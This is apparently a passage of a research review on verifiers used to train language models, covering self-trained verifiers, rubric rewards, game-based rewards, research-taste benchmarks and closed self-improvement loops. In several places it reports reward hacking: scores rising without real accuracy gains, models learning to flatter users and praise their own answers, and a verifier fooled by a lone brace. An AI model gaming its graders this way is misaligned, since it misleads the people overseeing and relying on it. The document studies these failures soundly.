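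The experiment also included a model trained only to solve problems. Its accuracy at solving them rose from 30.0% to 47.5%, but its accuracy at judging held-out proofs did not change, and it became slightly worse on four other tests of judgement. In terms of the feedback coefficient c from the theory of repeated self-training, a large improvement in the generator did not improve the verifier. A loop of this kind would need to train its verifier separately.

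### Reasoning before the verdict

Early reward models returned a score directly. Many newer verifiers first write out their reasoning, which lets developers spend more computation on difficult cases or average the verdicts of several separate checks. *Generative Verifiers* (2024), which describes an early verifier of this kind, gave the model that wrote the training critiques a reference solution, because errors are easier to point out when the right solution is available.

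Such verifiers need few labels because the underlying model can already reason. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked a reasoning model to check solutions from PRM800K and kept 1,000 of its written checks that agreed with the human labels at every step. Training on these checks, which cover about 8,000 steps, produced a better verifier than training a direct scorer on all 712,000 labelled steps. Part of the gain came more from returning usable verdicts reliably than from better judgement. Before training, the models often repeated themselves until they ran out of space, or tried to solve the problem themselves and never returned a usable verdict.

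Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Variation in Verification* that verifiers tend to write their own solution and compare the candidate solution with it. On hard problems, 39% of the wrongly rejected answers involved a mistake in the verifier's own solution. Such verifiers are therefore least reliable on problems they can't solve, which are the problems where a verifier would be most valuable.

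### Planted errors

Training examples can also be made by adding mistakes to correct work. Adding a mistake is easier than finding one, because whoever adds it knows where it is, while the verifier has to search for it. A fairly weak model can therefore create training examples for a stronger one from any trustworthy proof.

*SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a contest between two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model. One copy, the planter, rewrites a correct step so that it is subtly wrong, and the other, the critic, tries to detect the error. An error counts only if a third model reaches the right answer in at least 75% of its completions from the original step and in none from the altered one. The critic is rewarded for catching a valid error, and the planter for getting one past the critic. Over successive rounds, the critic's accuracy on ProcessBench, a set of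 solutions with human labels, rose from 70.8% to 77.7%. The planter was weaker, so the researchers matched its newer version against an older critic to keep the contest even.

The contest comes from prover-verifier games, proposed by Anil and colleagues in 2021, in which a prover learns to give answers that a verifier can check. Kirchner and colleagues applied the idea to language models in 2024, using a powerful prover and a weak verifier. Their main aim was legibility. Chen and colleagues note that the model's solutions became easier to follow but its performance fell.

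A verifier can learn to spot planted errors and still miss natural ones. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to notice and correct planted mistakes in multiplication problems and 4 × 4 Sudokus. On Sudoku, one model recognised 94% of the planted errors but only 8% of errors that arose naturally. Unrealistic planted errors don't seem to explain the result, because in multiplication the program that planted them could reproduce more than 95% of the natural errors exactly, given 10,000 tries at each. These models learned by imitation and had to correct a solution while writing it, so the result may not apply to a separate critic that learns by reinforcement. The critic in the contest did improve on natural errors, which are the ones a verifier needs to catch.

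A verifier trained mostly on flawed proofs learns to reject too much. The roughly 2,000 expert annotations in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) covered mostly wrong proofs, so models did the reverse of planting errors and repaired some of these proofs using the experts' suggestions. The repaired versions became examples of good work.

### Self-trained verification

The method of Wu and Raghunathan starts from an observation about reference solutions. A model that can't find the flaw in a solution can often find it when it also sees a correct one, because it only has to compare the two. The same model can therefore act as teacher and student:

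1. A generator attempts a problem.
2. The student sees the problem and the attempt. It writes a verdict and a criticism.
3. The teacher, which is the same model with the reference solution added to its prompt, assigns its own probabilities to each next word of the student's text.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The full training objective has two parts:

loss = (difference between student and teacher) + λ × (loss for wrong verdicts)

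The second part uses the answer key to train the verdict, with weight λ. After training, the student works without reference solutions. No stronger model is involved, so the new information comes from those solutions.

Wu and Raghunathan tested the method with Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, as both generator and verifier. The generator writes a solution, the verifier accepts it or rejects it with a criticism, and the generator revises rejected solutions, for up to 20 rounds. The test had about 150 "Hard" competition problems, each of which the model had solved in fewer than a fifth of 32 attempts, and about 150 "Hardest" problems, which it had never solved.

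In mathematics, the trained verifier at most doubled final accuracy compared with the untrained one. Accuracy rose by about a third on the Hard problems, from 20.6% to 27.4%, and reached 5.5% on the Hardest problems. Without a verifier, Qwen3-32B, a model four times as large, scored 17.8% on the Hard problems and 2.7% on the Hardest.

The gains on scientific questions were much larger. The table gives accuracy in percent.

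| Set-up | Hard science | Hardest science |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no verifier | 11.5 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained verifier | 11.4 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, self-trained verifier | 42.4 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, no verifier | 25.1 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3-235B, no verifier | 23.6 | 8.0 |

The researchers repeated the whole procedure, including the reference solutions, on science data. The rise from 1.5% to 21% therefore shows that the procedure works in a second field, but not that a verifier trained on mathematics can judge science. The comparison with larger models is also uneven because the small model could revise its answers many times.

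Three baselines gave little or no improvement. Rewarding the verifier only for correct verdicts helped slightly, probably because a verdict doesn't teach a model where the flaw lies. Training the student to copy the teacher's criticisms gave no gain. Wu and Raghunathan suggest that a student trained this way makes mistakes once its own wording departs from the teacher's, whereas their method trains it on text it wrote itself. Rewarding criticisms that a second model rated highly also had little effect. DeepSeek had developed that approach, but the researchers lacked its rating model and used GPT-5.2 instead, so the result is weak evidence against DeepSeek's version.

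In one experiment, the researchers replaced the verifier's verdicts with perfect ones and varied only the criticism. On Hard problems, criticism from the untrained model added 5.2 points over a bare rejection, and criticism from the trained verifier added another 3.2. Training also improved the verdicts. When both verifiers accepted the same share of solutions, those the trained one accepted were three to five times as likely to be correct. With the untrained verifier, scores rose from round to round but accuracy did not improve, which is a form of reward hacking that needs no training.

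For the original generator, revision also beat drawing the same number of independent attempts and choosing among them. Criticism can lead a generator to solutions it would almost never sample unprompted, so revision is less constrained by the coverage limit on pure sharpening. A trained 4-billion-parameter verifier raised the 8-billion-parameter generator to 26.4% on Hard problems, close to the 27.4% it reached with a verifier of its own size.

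**Beyond the RLVR plateau.** Wu and Raghunathan also trained a generator by RLVR until it stopped improving, then continued training it inside the revision loop. A frozen verifier supplied criticism, and the reward still came from the answer key. Afterwards, the generator's first-attempt accuracy with no verifier present rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on Hard mathematics problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the Hardest. The same amount of extra RLVR gave no gain. The next table shows accuracy in percent, averaged across the two groups of problems.

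| Generator's training | First attempt | After 20 rounds of revision |
|---|---|---|
| RLVR only | 23.7 | 30.4 |
| RLVR with the first half of the reference solution as a hint | 29.1 | 38.5 |
| Revision loop with the model's own criticism | 29.8 | 39.4 |
| Revision loop with the self-trained verifier | 31.2 | 43.3 |

Of the 7.5 points gained on the first attempt, 6.1 came without the trained verifier. Wu and Raghunathan say in their summary that most of the training gain comes from the loop itself. A better verifier added only 1.4 points to what the generator could do alone, though it helped more during revision. The reward came from the answer key, so the generator gained nothing by fooling the verifier. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the verifier would stay accurate if its verdicts were the reward.

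In one published example, the generator gave a wrong answer to a problem about a slow watch, and the trained verifier correctly rejected it. But in its criticism, the verifier called an elapsed time of 140 hours incorrect and then gave 140 hours as the correct value.

### Checking the criticism

DeepSeek had met the same weakness, a correct verdict with a false reason, when it trained a verifier for proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample with a short rubric. A complete proof earned 1, a sound proof with minor gaps 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. The verifier lists the problems it finds and predicts the score. Its reward, provided it follows the required format, is:

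1 − |predicted score − expert score|

A verifier can receive the full reward for giving a flawed proof the right score, even if it invents the flaw. The mathematicians therefore graded the verifier's criticisms too, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned from those grades to judge whether the alleged flaws exist and justify the score. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating raised the average quality of the criticisms from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the predicted scores less accurate. The meta-verifier also produced these quality ratings, so they may overstate the improvement.

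Here the learned verifier directly rewarded the generator. The generator had to write a proof and then assess it. The proof counted for 76% of the reward and the assessment for 24%, so claiming that a flawed proof was correct reduced the reward. To give the verifier new training examples as the generator improved, the team ran it many times on each new proof and had the meta-verifier vote on every alleged flaw. A proof received the lowest score that enough valid criticisms supported, or full marks if there were none. The team sent unclear cases to experts or discarded them. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels completely replaced human ones.

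For the hardest problems, the final model kept a pool of candidate proofs, ran 64 checks on each and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. It also reached gold-medal level on China's 2024 national olympiad, solving four of six problems and part of a fifth.

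Of the systems in this group, DeepSeekMath-V2 offers the best evidence that a learned verifier can stay useful while a generator trains against it, because the team kept retraining the verifier on the generator's newest proofs. But its competition scores also reflect a better generator and a very large search, so they don't measure the verifier's contribution alone. Some of the paper's other comparisons use the system's own verifier as the judge.

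### Combining weak verifiers

Combining many mediocre verifiers can also produce a good one. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) combined 33 existing reward models and prompted judges in a system called Weaver, which gives more weight to the more accurate verifiers. Weaver works out each verifier's accuracy from how often the verifiers agree. It needs known answers for only about 1% of the questions, to estimate how often the generator is right.

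An invented example shows how this is possible. Suppose half of all answers are right, each verifier is as accurate on right answers as on wrong ones, and the verifiers' errors are independent. Verifiers A and B agree on 74% of answers, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%. If all three are better than chance, these figures fit only if A is 90% accurate, B 80% and C 60%. The calculation fails when verifiers share a bias, because they agree often and so look more accurate than they are. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each additional verifier helped less, which they attribute partly to shared biases on hard examples.

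Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four sets covering mathematics, science and general knowledge. Its first answer was right 68.4% of the time, and its most common answer was right 72.2% of the time. The answer Weaver chose was right 87.7% of the time, slightly better than the 86.7% of o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. Picking a right answer whenever Llama had written one would have scored 91.9%, so Weaver gained 19.3 of the 23.5 percentage points that better selection could add to the first-answer score. A sudden jump could draw on this kind of unused ability, although these questions all have short answers and Llama often found the right one.

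Running all the verifiers on 100 answers took 35.35 exaFLOPs per question, where one exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations. The team then trained a model with only 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's combined scores. It kept about 98% of the accuracy and cut the computation by about 97%, to 1.01 exaFLOPs. The paper's figure of 99.97% seems to count only the computation used for verification. The small model was trained on 80% of the questions in a test set and tested on the remaining 20%, so it is specialized for one kind of question. On a set of olympiad problems where correct answers were scarce, even the full system had trouble finding them.

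### Harder problems, stronger generators and other fields

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, measured how accuracy falls between competition and research mathematics. In their system, one model searches a proof for possible errors, first as a whole and then in smaller pieces, and a second model decides whether each alleged error is real and serious. To train the second model on wrong proofs, the researchers showed an untrained copy of it the reference solution and labelled an error as serious if at least three of five checks agreed. The table gives the false acceptance rate when each system may wrongly reject at most 5% of good proofs.

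| Method | Putnam competition proofs | Research-level proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated votes on the whole proof | 62% | 64% |
| Separate search and checking | 30% | 42% |
| The same, with a trained checker | 10% | 38% |

The trained checker had seen no research-level problems, and it lost most of its advantage on them. If 1% of attempts were correct, about 8% of the competition proofs it accepted would be correct, but only about 2.5% of the research proofs. These rates are somewhat optimistic because the researchers set the rejection threshold on the test data. However, they deliberately used weaker models. With frontier models in the same roles and no extra training, the system found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints it reviewed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main conclusions still held after revision.

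Verifiers tend to miss more of the errors that stronger generators make. Zhou and colleagues had 15 models, all from 2025 or earlier, judge one another's answers without special training. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Strong models tend to build a coherent argument on an early mistake, which is harder to spot than the contradictions and visible slips of weak models. On strong generators' answers, GPT-4o improved selection hardly more than a 7-billion-parameter model did. Self-trained verification still worked with a generator that had already gone through RLVR, but Wu and Raghunathan trained a new verifier from that generator, so the result doesn't show that an existing verifier can still judge a generator that has improved.

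Few experiments measure how reliable verifiers remain while a generator trains against them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors in RLVR, found only seven studies that had tested defences against exploitable false acceptances during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. In the work it reviewed, stronger verifiers improved training only slightly, and their developers rarely reported the verifiers' own false acceptances.

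The clearest result on new fields comes from Khalifa and colleagues, who trained a verifier only on mathematics. When it was used to select answers to physics questions and programming tasks, it beat direct scorers trained on all of PRM800K by 8% and 4.5%, respectively. Checking a chain of reasoning is therefore partly a general skill. But answers in both fields, like those in mathematics, can be checked against a key or a test, and the researchers needed such answers to measure the gain.

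## Experiments with verifiers for work that has no answer key

An essay, a medical reply or a research plan can be good in many ways, so its quality can't be judged by comparing it with a single stored answer. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) adds that such work often meets only part of a request. A report can be accurate but incomplete and badly presented, and a single pass-or-fail verdict doesn't show which part went wrong. To train on these tasks, developers still need a numerical score for each attempt. The methods for producing that score differ mainly in where they get information about quality.

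| Method | How an attempt gets its score | Source of information about quality |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based matching | A model decides whether a free-form answer means the same as a stored one | The author of the stored answer |
| Likelihood of a reference answer | A program reads off how probable the generator finds the stored answer after its reasoning | The author of the stored answer |
| Model judge | A model gives the work an overall score or picks the better of two pieces | The text and human preferences the judge learned from |
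| Rubric | A model checks the work against a list of criteria | The author of the rubric, plus the judge's reading of each criterion |
| Conversion into a game | Models try to work out a hidden fact from one another's work | The hidden fact, plus the models' own judgement |

Matching and likelihood scoring make a task checkable because a correct answer exists and the only difficulty is comparing an attempt with it. Judges, rubrics and games supply a proxy score that usually rises with quality but can also rise when quality does not.

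### Comparing free-form answers with a reference

Many questions outside mathematics have a correct answer that a simple program can't recognise. "It gives off carbon dioxide" and "CO2 evolves" mean the same thing but share no words. For *General-Reasoner* (2025), Ma, Liu and colleagues collected about 230,000 questions from the web, in physics, chemistry, finance and other fields, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to decide whether a generator's answer matches the stored one. This extends RLVR to many more subjects, but the generator now trains against a learned verifier. The mathematics verifier that accepted a single opening brace was also used to match answers against stored ones.

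Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, dropped the verifier. In their method, VeriFree, the generator writes only its reasoning. A program then appends the stored answer and calculates how probable the generator finds it:

reward = P(stored answer | question, reasoning)

If the stored answer has a probability of 60% after one chain of reasoning and 10% after another, the rewards are 0.6 and 0.1. Sampling an answer and checking it would give a reward of 1 or 0, which is noisier and has the same average only when a single wording counts as correct. On multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge, which a program can mark, VeriFree matched or beat training with a verifier.

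The method doesn't extend easily to essays. The probability of any particular 800-word essay is close to zero whatever reasoning comes before it, and that probability depends heavily on word choice.

### Model judges

The simplest proxy is to ask a language model how good the work is. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of clear preferences between chatbot replies, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%. The language-model judges tended to favour longer replies and whichever reply came first.

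Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) object in *From RLVR to RLSVR* that a model judge introduces bias, adds computation to every attempt and limits the generator to the judge's competence. That limit can't be strict, since a 4-billion-parameter verifier improved an 8-billion-parameter generator in the experiments on self-trained verification.

Judges can also be far too lenient. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compares models' verdicts on research proposals with those of experts. With a standard prompt, Llama 3.3 70B recognised every proposal that the experts considered sound, but it caught only 5.4% of the unsound ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it caught 55.6% of the unsound proposals but recognised only 74.4% of the sound ones. If only one proposal in 100 were sound, sound proposals would make up 1.1% of those accepted with the standard prompt and 1.7% with the more aggressive one.

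### From rubric to reward

A rubric replaces one vague question with several narrower ones. *HealthBench* (2025), OpenAI's test of medical conversations, uses criteria that 262 physicians wrote for 5,000 conversations. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and a model decides whether a reply meets it. The reply's score is its total points divided by the highest possible total.

The following example uses the same scoring rule with invented criteria. A patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe for back pain, and a generator writes four replies.

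| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C | Reply D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | +10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist first | +5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care | +4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses plain language | +3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Calls a particular dose of ibuprofen safe | −8 | 0 | −8 | 0 | 0 |
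| **Total** | | 18 | 4 | 13 | 8 |
| **Reward (total ÷ 22)** | | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| **Advantage** | | +1.38 | −1.28 | +0.43 | −0.52 |

The last row gives each reply's advantage, calculated the same way as for DeepSeek-R1. Training would make replies A and C more likely and replies B and D less likely. But if the judge mistook a vague remark in reply D for the warning about bleeding, that single error would raise D's reward from 0.36 to 0.82, level with the best reply, and training would make D more likely instead.

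The rubric also gives no credit for anything its author left out. None of these criteria rewards asking about kidney disease, so training would not encourage the generator to ask. Generators can learn to get high scores from the judge in ways the author didn't foresee. During the training described in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), models learned to open with compliments to the user and to praise their own answers. The developers added another rubric to penalise both habits.

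### What rubric training achieves

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on rubrics with training it on a judge's single overall score. Language models wrote the rubrics, using reference answers as a guide. On HealthBench, the best rubric method scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training on overall scores. A model graded the HealthBench replies against criteria written by physicians, so the result is stronger evidence than a model's general impression but weaker than physicians reading the replies themselves.

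Experts did grade the plans in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025). Goel, Hazra and colleagues had a model extract research goals and criteria for a good plan from published papers. A Qwen model with 30 billion parameters wrote plans, and a frozen copy of the same model scored them using the criteria. The judge's only advantage over the generator was access to these criteria, so the information about quality came from the papers. The teacher in self-trained verification got its advantage from a reference solution in much the same way.

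In 225 hours of evaluation, machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plan to the original model's for 70% of the research goals and approved 84% of the rubrics. A panel of frontier models graded the plans for medical research and recent preprints, where the relative improvement was 12% to 22%. The expert result is better evidence that rubric training can improve work that has no answer key, although the experts did not carry out the plans.

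### Turning an open task into a game

To avoid scoring quality directly, Wang and colleagues use reinforcement learning with self-verifiable rewards (RLSVR), a general approach that converts an open task into one with a hidden fact that a program can check. Their system, SpyRL, is based on the party game Who Is the Spy?

1. A program gives five players, all played by the model, the same task, such as summarising a government report. Four of them, the civilians, receive the whole report. The fifth, the spy, receives a copy with a continuous 20% of the text masked.
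2. Each player writes a summary.
3. The players read all five summaries and vote on which one the spy wrote.
4. The program knows who the spy is, so it rewards correct votes. It also rewards players whose summaries attract little suspicion.

The rewards for writing are:

spy's reward = −β(m_s − m̄)

civilian's reward = (β/4)(m_s − m̄) − λ(m − m̄)

Here m_s is the number of votes against the spy, m the number against the civilian in question, and m̄ the average number of votes per civilian. β weights the competition between the spy and the civilians, and λ weights the competition among the civilians. Suppose both weights are 1, the spy gets three votes, and one of the four civilians gets the other two. The average is 0.5 votes per civilian. The spy receives −2.5, the civilian with two votes −0.875, and the other three civilians 1.125 each, so the rewards add up to zero.

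The hidden identity is a real answer key for the voting. The reward for writing is still a proxy because it depends on the votes of five learned judges, and Wang and colleagues mark it as non-verifiable in their outline of the algorithm. Training with this key teaches the judges to detect missing information, which is close to what readers care about in a summary. That skill is less closely tied to quality in creative writing, where the program masks part of the story prompt.

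The proxy still worked fairly well. Across 100 games, the summaries and stories that received more votes tended to rank lower when GPT-4o assessed their quality. In comparisons of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after training, GPT-4o chose the trained model's summaries 75.4% of the time and its stories 77.3% of the time.

People reached a similar verdict on stories from a 4-billion-parameter model. Ten PhD students ranked anonymous stories for 400 prompts. They preferred the trained model's stories to the untrained model's in 80% of comparisons on one set of prompts and 85% on the other. This is better evidence than GPT-4o's preferences alone, but each student assessed a different 40 prompts, so the experiment doesn't show how much readers agreed with each other.

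Wang and colleagues also compared SpyRL with rubric training. When Qwen3.5-27B did the rubric scoring, SpyRL's stories beat the rubric-trained model's in 59.3% and 56.2% of comparisons on the two sets. When GPT-4o did the scoring, SpyRL won 48.9% and 48.2%, roughly a draw. The rubric scoring cost about $200 with Qwen and $900 with GPT-4o, while SpyRL needed no outside judge. GPT-4o also judged the final comparison, which may have favoured the model trained on its scores.

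The gains did not always carry over to other tasks. A model that played the game with summaries also became better at creative writing, winning 59.1% of comparisons with the untrained model. One that played with mathematics became worse at writing, winning only 40.9%, and lost most comparisons on each of the five sets of summaries. These results come from one small model, but they count against the idea that skill in checkable subjects automatically improves everything else.

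### OpenAI's "universal verifier"

A verifier that worked across many subjects would come closer to what the argument for a sudden jump requires. In August 2025, The Information reported in *Inside OpenAI's Rocky Path to GPT-5* that OpenAI had been developing a "universal verifier", in which one language model consults various sources to check and grade another's answers during reinforcement learning. The report doesn't show how often the verifier is wrong or whether it stays accurate while the other model trains against it.

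The previous month, an experimental OpenAI model had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, writing its proofs in ordinary prose. Three former medallists graded the proofs independently and agreed on the scores. Alexander Wei, one of the researchers, credited general-purpose reinforcement learning rather than methods specific to mathematics. His colleague Noam Brown said new techniques had made the models much better at tasks that are hard to verify.

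Whether the result supports a claim about hard-to-verify work depends on what counts as hard. A prose proof is much harder to check than a final number, because no simple program can mark it and an expert may need hours to do so. But a proof is either valid or invalid, trained markers usually agree, and every olympiad problem has a known solution. A business strategy or a research proposal has none of these advantages.

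DeepSeekMath-V2 later solved the same number of problems with a verifier trained on mathematicians' scores for proofs. A system can therefore achieve such an olympiad result with a verifier built for one subject, so OpenAI's success isn't strong evidence that it had a universal verifier. Experts' grades for work in several subjects, together with the verifier's error rates, would be more informative.

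### TASTE: judging research proposals

For AI systems that improve themselves, the most important hard-to-verify skill is research judgement, the ability to choose which problems, experiments and results deserve effort or trust. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured one part of this skill by testing whether models can predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher prefers.

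The team started with 93 proposals that people had written for a research fellowship at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that could have inspired them. The team discarded weak questions and added some of its own, leaving 45, and Claude wrote three new proposals for each. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. For each question, four of them scored the proposals independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

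To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair. Guessing would give 50%.

| Judgements included | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All | 53% | 49% |
| Strong confidence only | 59% | 68% |

Overall, the experts' preferences agreed about as often as they would by chance. Discussion seemed to help only when researchers felt sure of their judgement. Even that is uncertain, because the two figures for strong confidence are based on just 76 and 65 comparisons. When the team also required the scores to differ by at least two points, agreement rose to 83%, but fewer than 20 pairs remained.

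Transcripts of the discussions show why the experts disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal. In 23%, they had different expectations about how a technique or a future AI system would behave, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. More careful reading would prevent the misreadings. It may take an experiment to settle which expectations are right, and even then the experts might still disagree about priorities.

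To get enough clear cases for the benchmark, the team also compared proposals written for different questions. It kept pairs where one researcher, the "anchor", had strong confidence in both scores and had placed them at least two points apart. The team allowed each proposal in at most ten pairs. Without this limit, one proposal would have appeared in 40 of 166 pairs. The final set has 92 pairs from 50 proposals and treats the anchor's preference as the correct answer.

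The estimate of 77% for human experts is based on scores from researchers who had not taken part in the anchor's discussion. For each proposal, the team picked one of these scores at random, then checked whether the anchor preferred the higher-scoring proposal in each pair. A more common comparison, which requires one other researcher to have scored both proposals, gave 83% but covered only 50 pairs.

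Neither figure is a ceiling for models. Suppose each pair has a truly better proposal, and two experts each identify it with the same probability a, making independent errors. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Agreement of 77% would then mean that each expert is right about 87% of the time, and a perfect judge would match the anchor's labels 87% of the time. For the unfiltered scores, where agreement was 53%, the same formula gives an accuracy of 62%, so a verifier trained on them would learn from very noisy labels. The formula doesn't account for mistakes that the experts share, so they could all be less accurate than their agreement suggests.

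The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and the lowest score was about 41%. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, and it may be larger because many pairs share a proposal. If all 19 models had guessed independently, there would still have been a roughly 40% to 50% chance that at least one reached 60%.

Other results suggest that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its accuracy rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning effort to 60% at the highest. When it scored proposals one at a time, its accuracy rose from 46% to 58%. No other model improved with effort in both tests.

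Some of the errors were systematic. When Baig and colleagues reversed the order of two proposals, models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question improved their accuracy by 17 points on pairs written for the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs, so the gain amounts to about three pairs. On the 74 pairs written for different questions, Fable 5 reached 69% accuracy.

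In the online discussion of *TASTE*, one reader pointed out that the human experts had talked to each other before giving their final scores, while the models had not. The TASTE team accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. It also argued that a capable reasoning model should benefit more from extra thinking time than from a staged debate. Another reader calculated that the experts had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable 5 had used little text to reason and couldn't search the web. The scores for both the experts and the model may therefore understate what careful judges could do.

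In its reply, the team also doubted that training for one hard-to-verify benchmark would transfer well to others, because models would probably be much stronger already if it did. If transfer is limited, developers would have to build verifiers one field at a time, which favours gradual progress over a sudden jump.

### Using later events as the answer key

Research judgement can be tested against what later happens in the field, as well as against expert opinion. *TastyBench*, an early-stage project, tested whether models could predict from summaries which papers would gather citations fastest. Frontier models did badly, but the project's researchers suspect that citation speed is a poor measure of quality. A paper can attract citations because its topic is fashionable or its dataset is convenient.

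*IdeaTaste* (2026) evaluates AI-written research proposals by comparing them with later publications. Six models received research literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four fields. The benchmark measured how closely these matched papers published in those fields in 2026. The models chose similar tasks and general methods to those in the papers, but rarely proposed the same concrete approaches.

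A score based on later papers could penalise a good idea because nobody else had it. To test this, experts compared AI proposals with the 2026 papers without knowing which were which. They rated the proposals that matched no human paper lowest, which suggests that most were weaker ideas rather than missed opportunities. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success, so a judge that gives too much weight to presentation would overrate them.

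## Experiments with closed loops: how far they improve and how they fail

A closed loop has to run for several rounds before anyone can tell whether its gains compound. Researchers have run such loops on logic puzzles and mathematics, where they can measure real progress with answers the model never sees. Most loops improved quickly and then leveled off, and some later got much worse.

### How a loop runs

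One round usually has five steps:

1. The model receives a set of problems without answers. In some systems it writes the problems itself.
2. It writes several solutions to each problem.
3. A verifier judges the solutions. This can be the same model with a different prompt, or a simple count of which answer comes up most often.
4. Training makes the solutions with good verdicts more likely.
5. The trained model starts the next round. The verifier either stays as it was or changes with the model.

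The early systems differed in how much outside information they used. In STaR, from 2022, a model wrote out its reasoning for many problems and trained on the reasoning that led to correct answers, then repeated the process. Its answers were checked against an answer key, so every round added outside information about correctness. In Self-Rewarding Language Models, from 2024, the model scored its own replies, so training changed both how it wrote and how it judged. R-Zero, from 2025, also did without a supply of problems. One copy of a model learned to write problems at the edge of what another copy could solve, and the solver's most common answer counted as correct. In their survey of 1,250 papers, Chen and colleagues report that this kind of self-play works very well where a program can check the answers, but that the problem writer tends to settle on a narrow range of problems that earn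 the reward, which leaves the solver with less to learn.

### Three rounds on logic puzzles

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) compared a closed loop with the same training on true labels. The models had to work out which people in a puzzle were knights, who always tell the truth, and which were knaves, who always lie. They trained on puzzles with two or three people and were then tested on puzzles with up to eight.

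For each training puzzle, the model wrote eight solutions and judged each one 16 times. In the first round, a solution counted as good if at least 60% of the verdicts were positive and as bad if at least 60% were negative. The loop discarded the rest and trained the model to make the good solutions more likely relative to the bad ones. The table shows the results for Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 4 billion parameters.

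| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0% |
| One round on its own verdicts | 40.7% |
| Two rounds on its own verdicts | 43.3% |
| Three rounds on its own verdicts | 44.1% |
| One round on true labels | 46.6% |
| Two rounds on its own verdicts, then one on true labels | 52.6% |

The three rounds added 9.7, 2.6 and 0.8 points, so each gain was roughly 30% of the one before. This implies a feedback coefficient c of about 0.3, and at that rate all further rounds together would add less than half a point. Even the 0.8-point gain is doubtful, because it came from one of four thresholds that Qi and colleagues tried in the third round, and the other three lowered accuracy.

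The last row shows that the model could still learn more from the puzzles. In the third round, with the same puzzles and the same starting model, using the model's own verdicts added 0.8 points, while using true labels added 9.3. On this task, checking was the limit on improvement, as the first premise of the argument for a jump requires.

The loop improved weaker models much less. The last column below divides the gain from one round of self-judgement by the gain from one round of true labels.

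| Model | Before | After own verdicts | After true labels | Share of the true-label gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 12.5% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.3% | 19.4% | 30.6% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 46.6% | 62% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 51.1% | 53.6% | 59% |

Qi and colleagues suggest that a model needs a starting accuracy of about 30% before its verdicts carry more signal than noise. Such a threshold is one way steady progress in base models could produce a sudden gain from self-training. But four models from two families are too few to show how sharp the threshold is, and the 4-billion-parameter model leveled off within three rounds of crossing it.

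A second version of the loop suggests a possible source of such a threshold. In this version, the verifier also wrote criticism, and the model revised its solution up to four times. In a sample of 100 cases, one revision by the 4-billion-parameter model corrected 27 wrong solutions and made 12 correct ones wrong. The 1-billion-parameter model spoiled about as many solutions as it corrected, and the loop brought no improvement. The 12-billion-parameter model reached 52.8%, achieving 87% of the gain from true labels.

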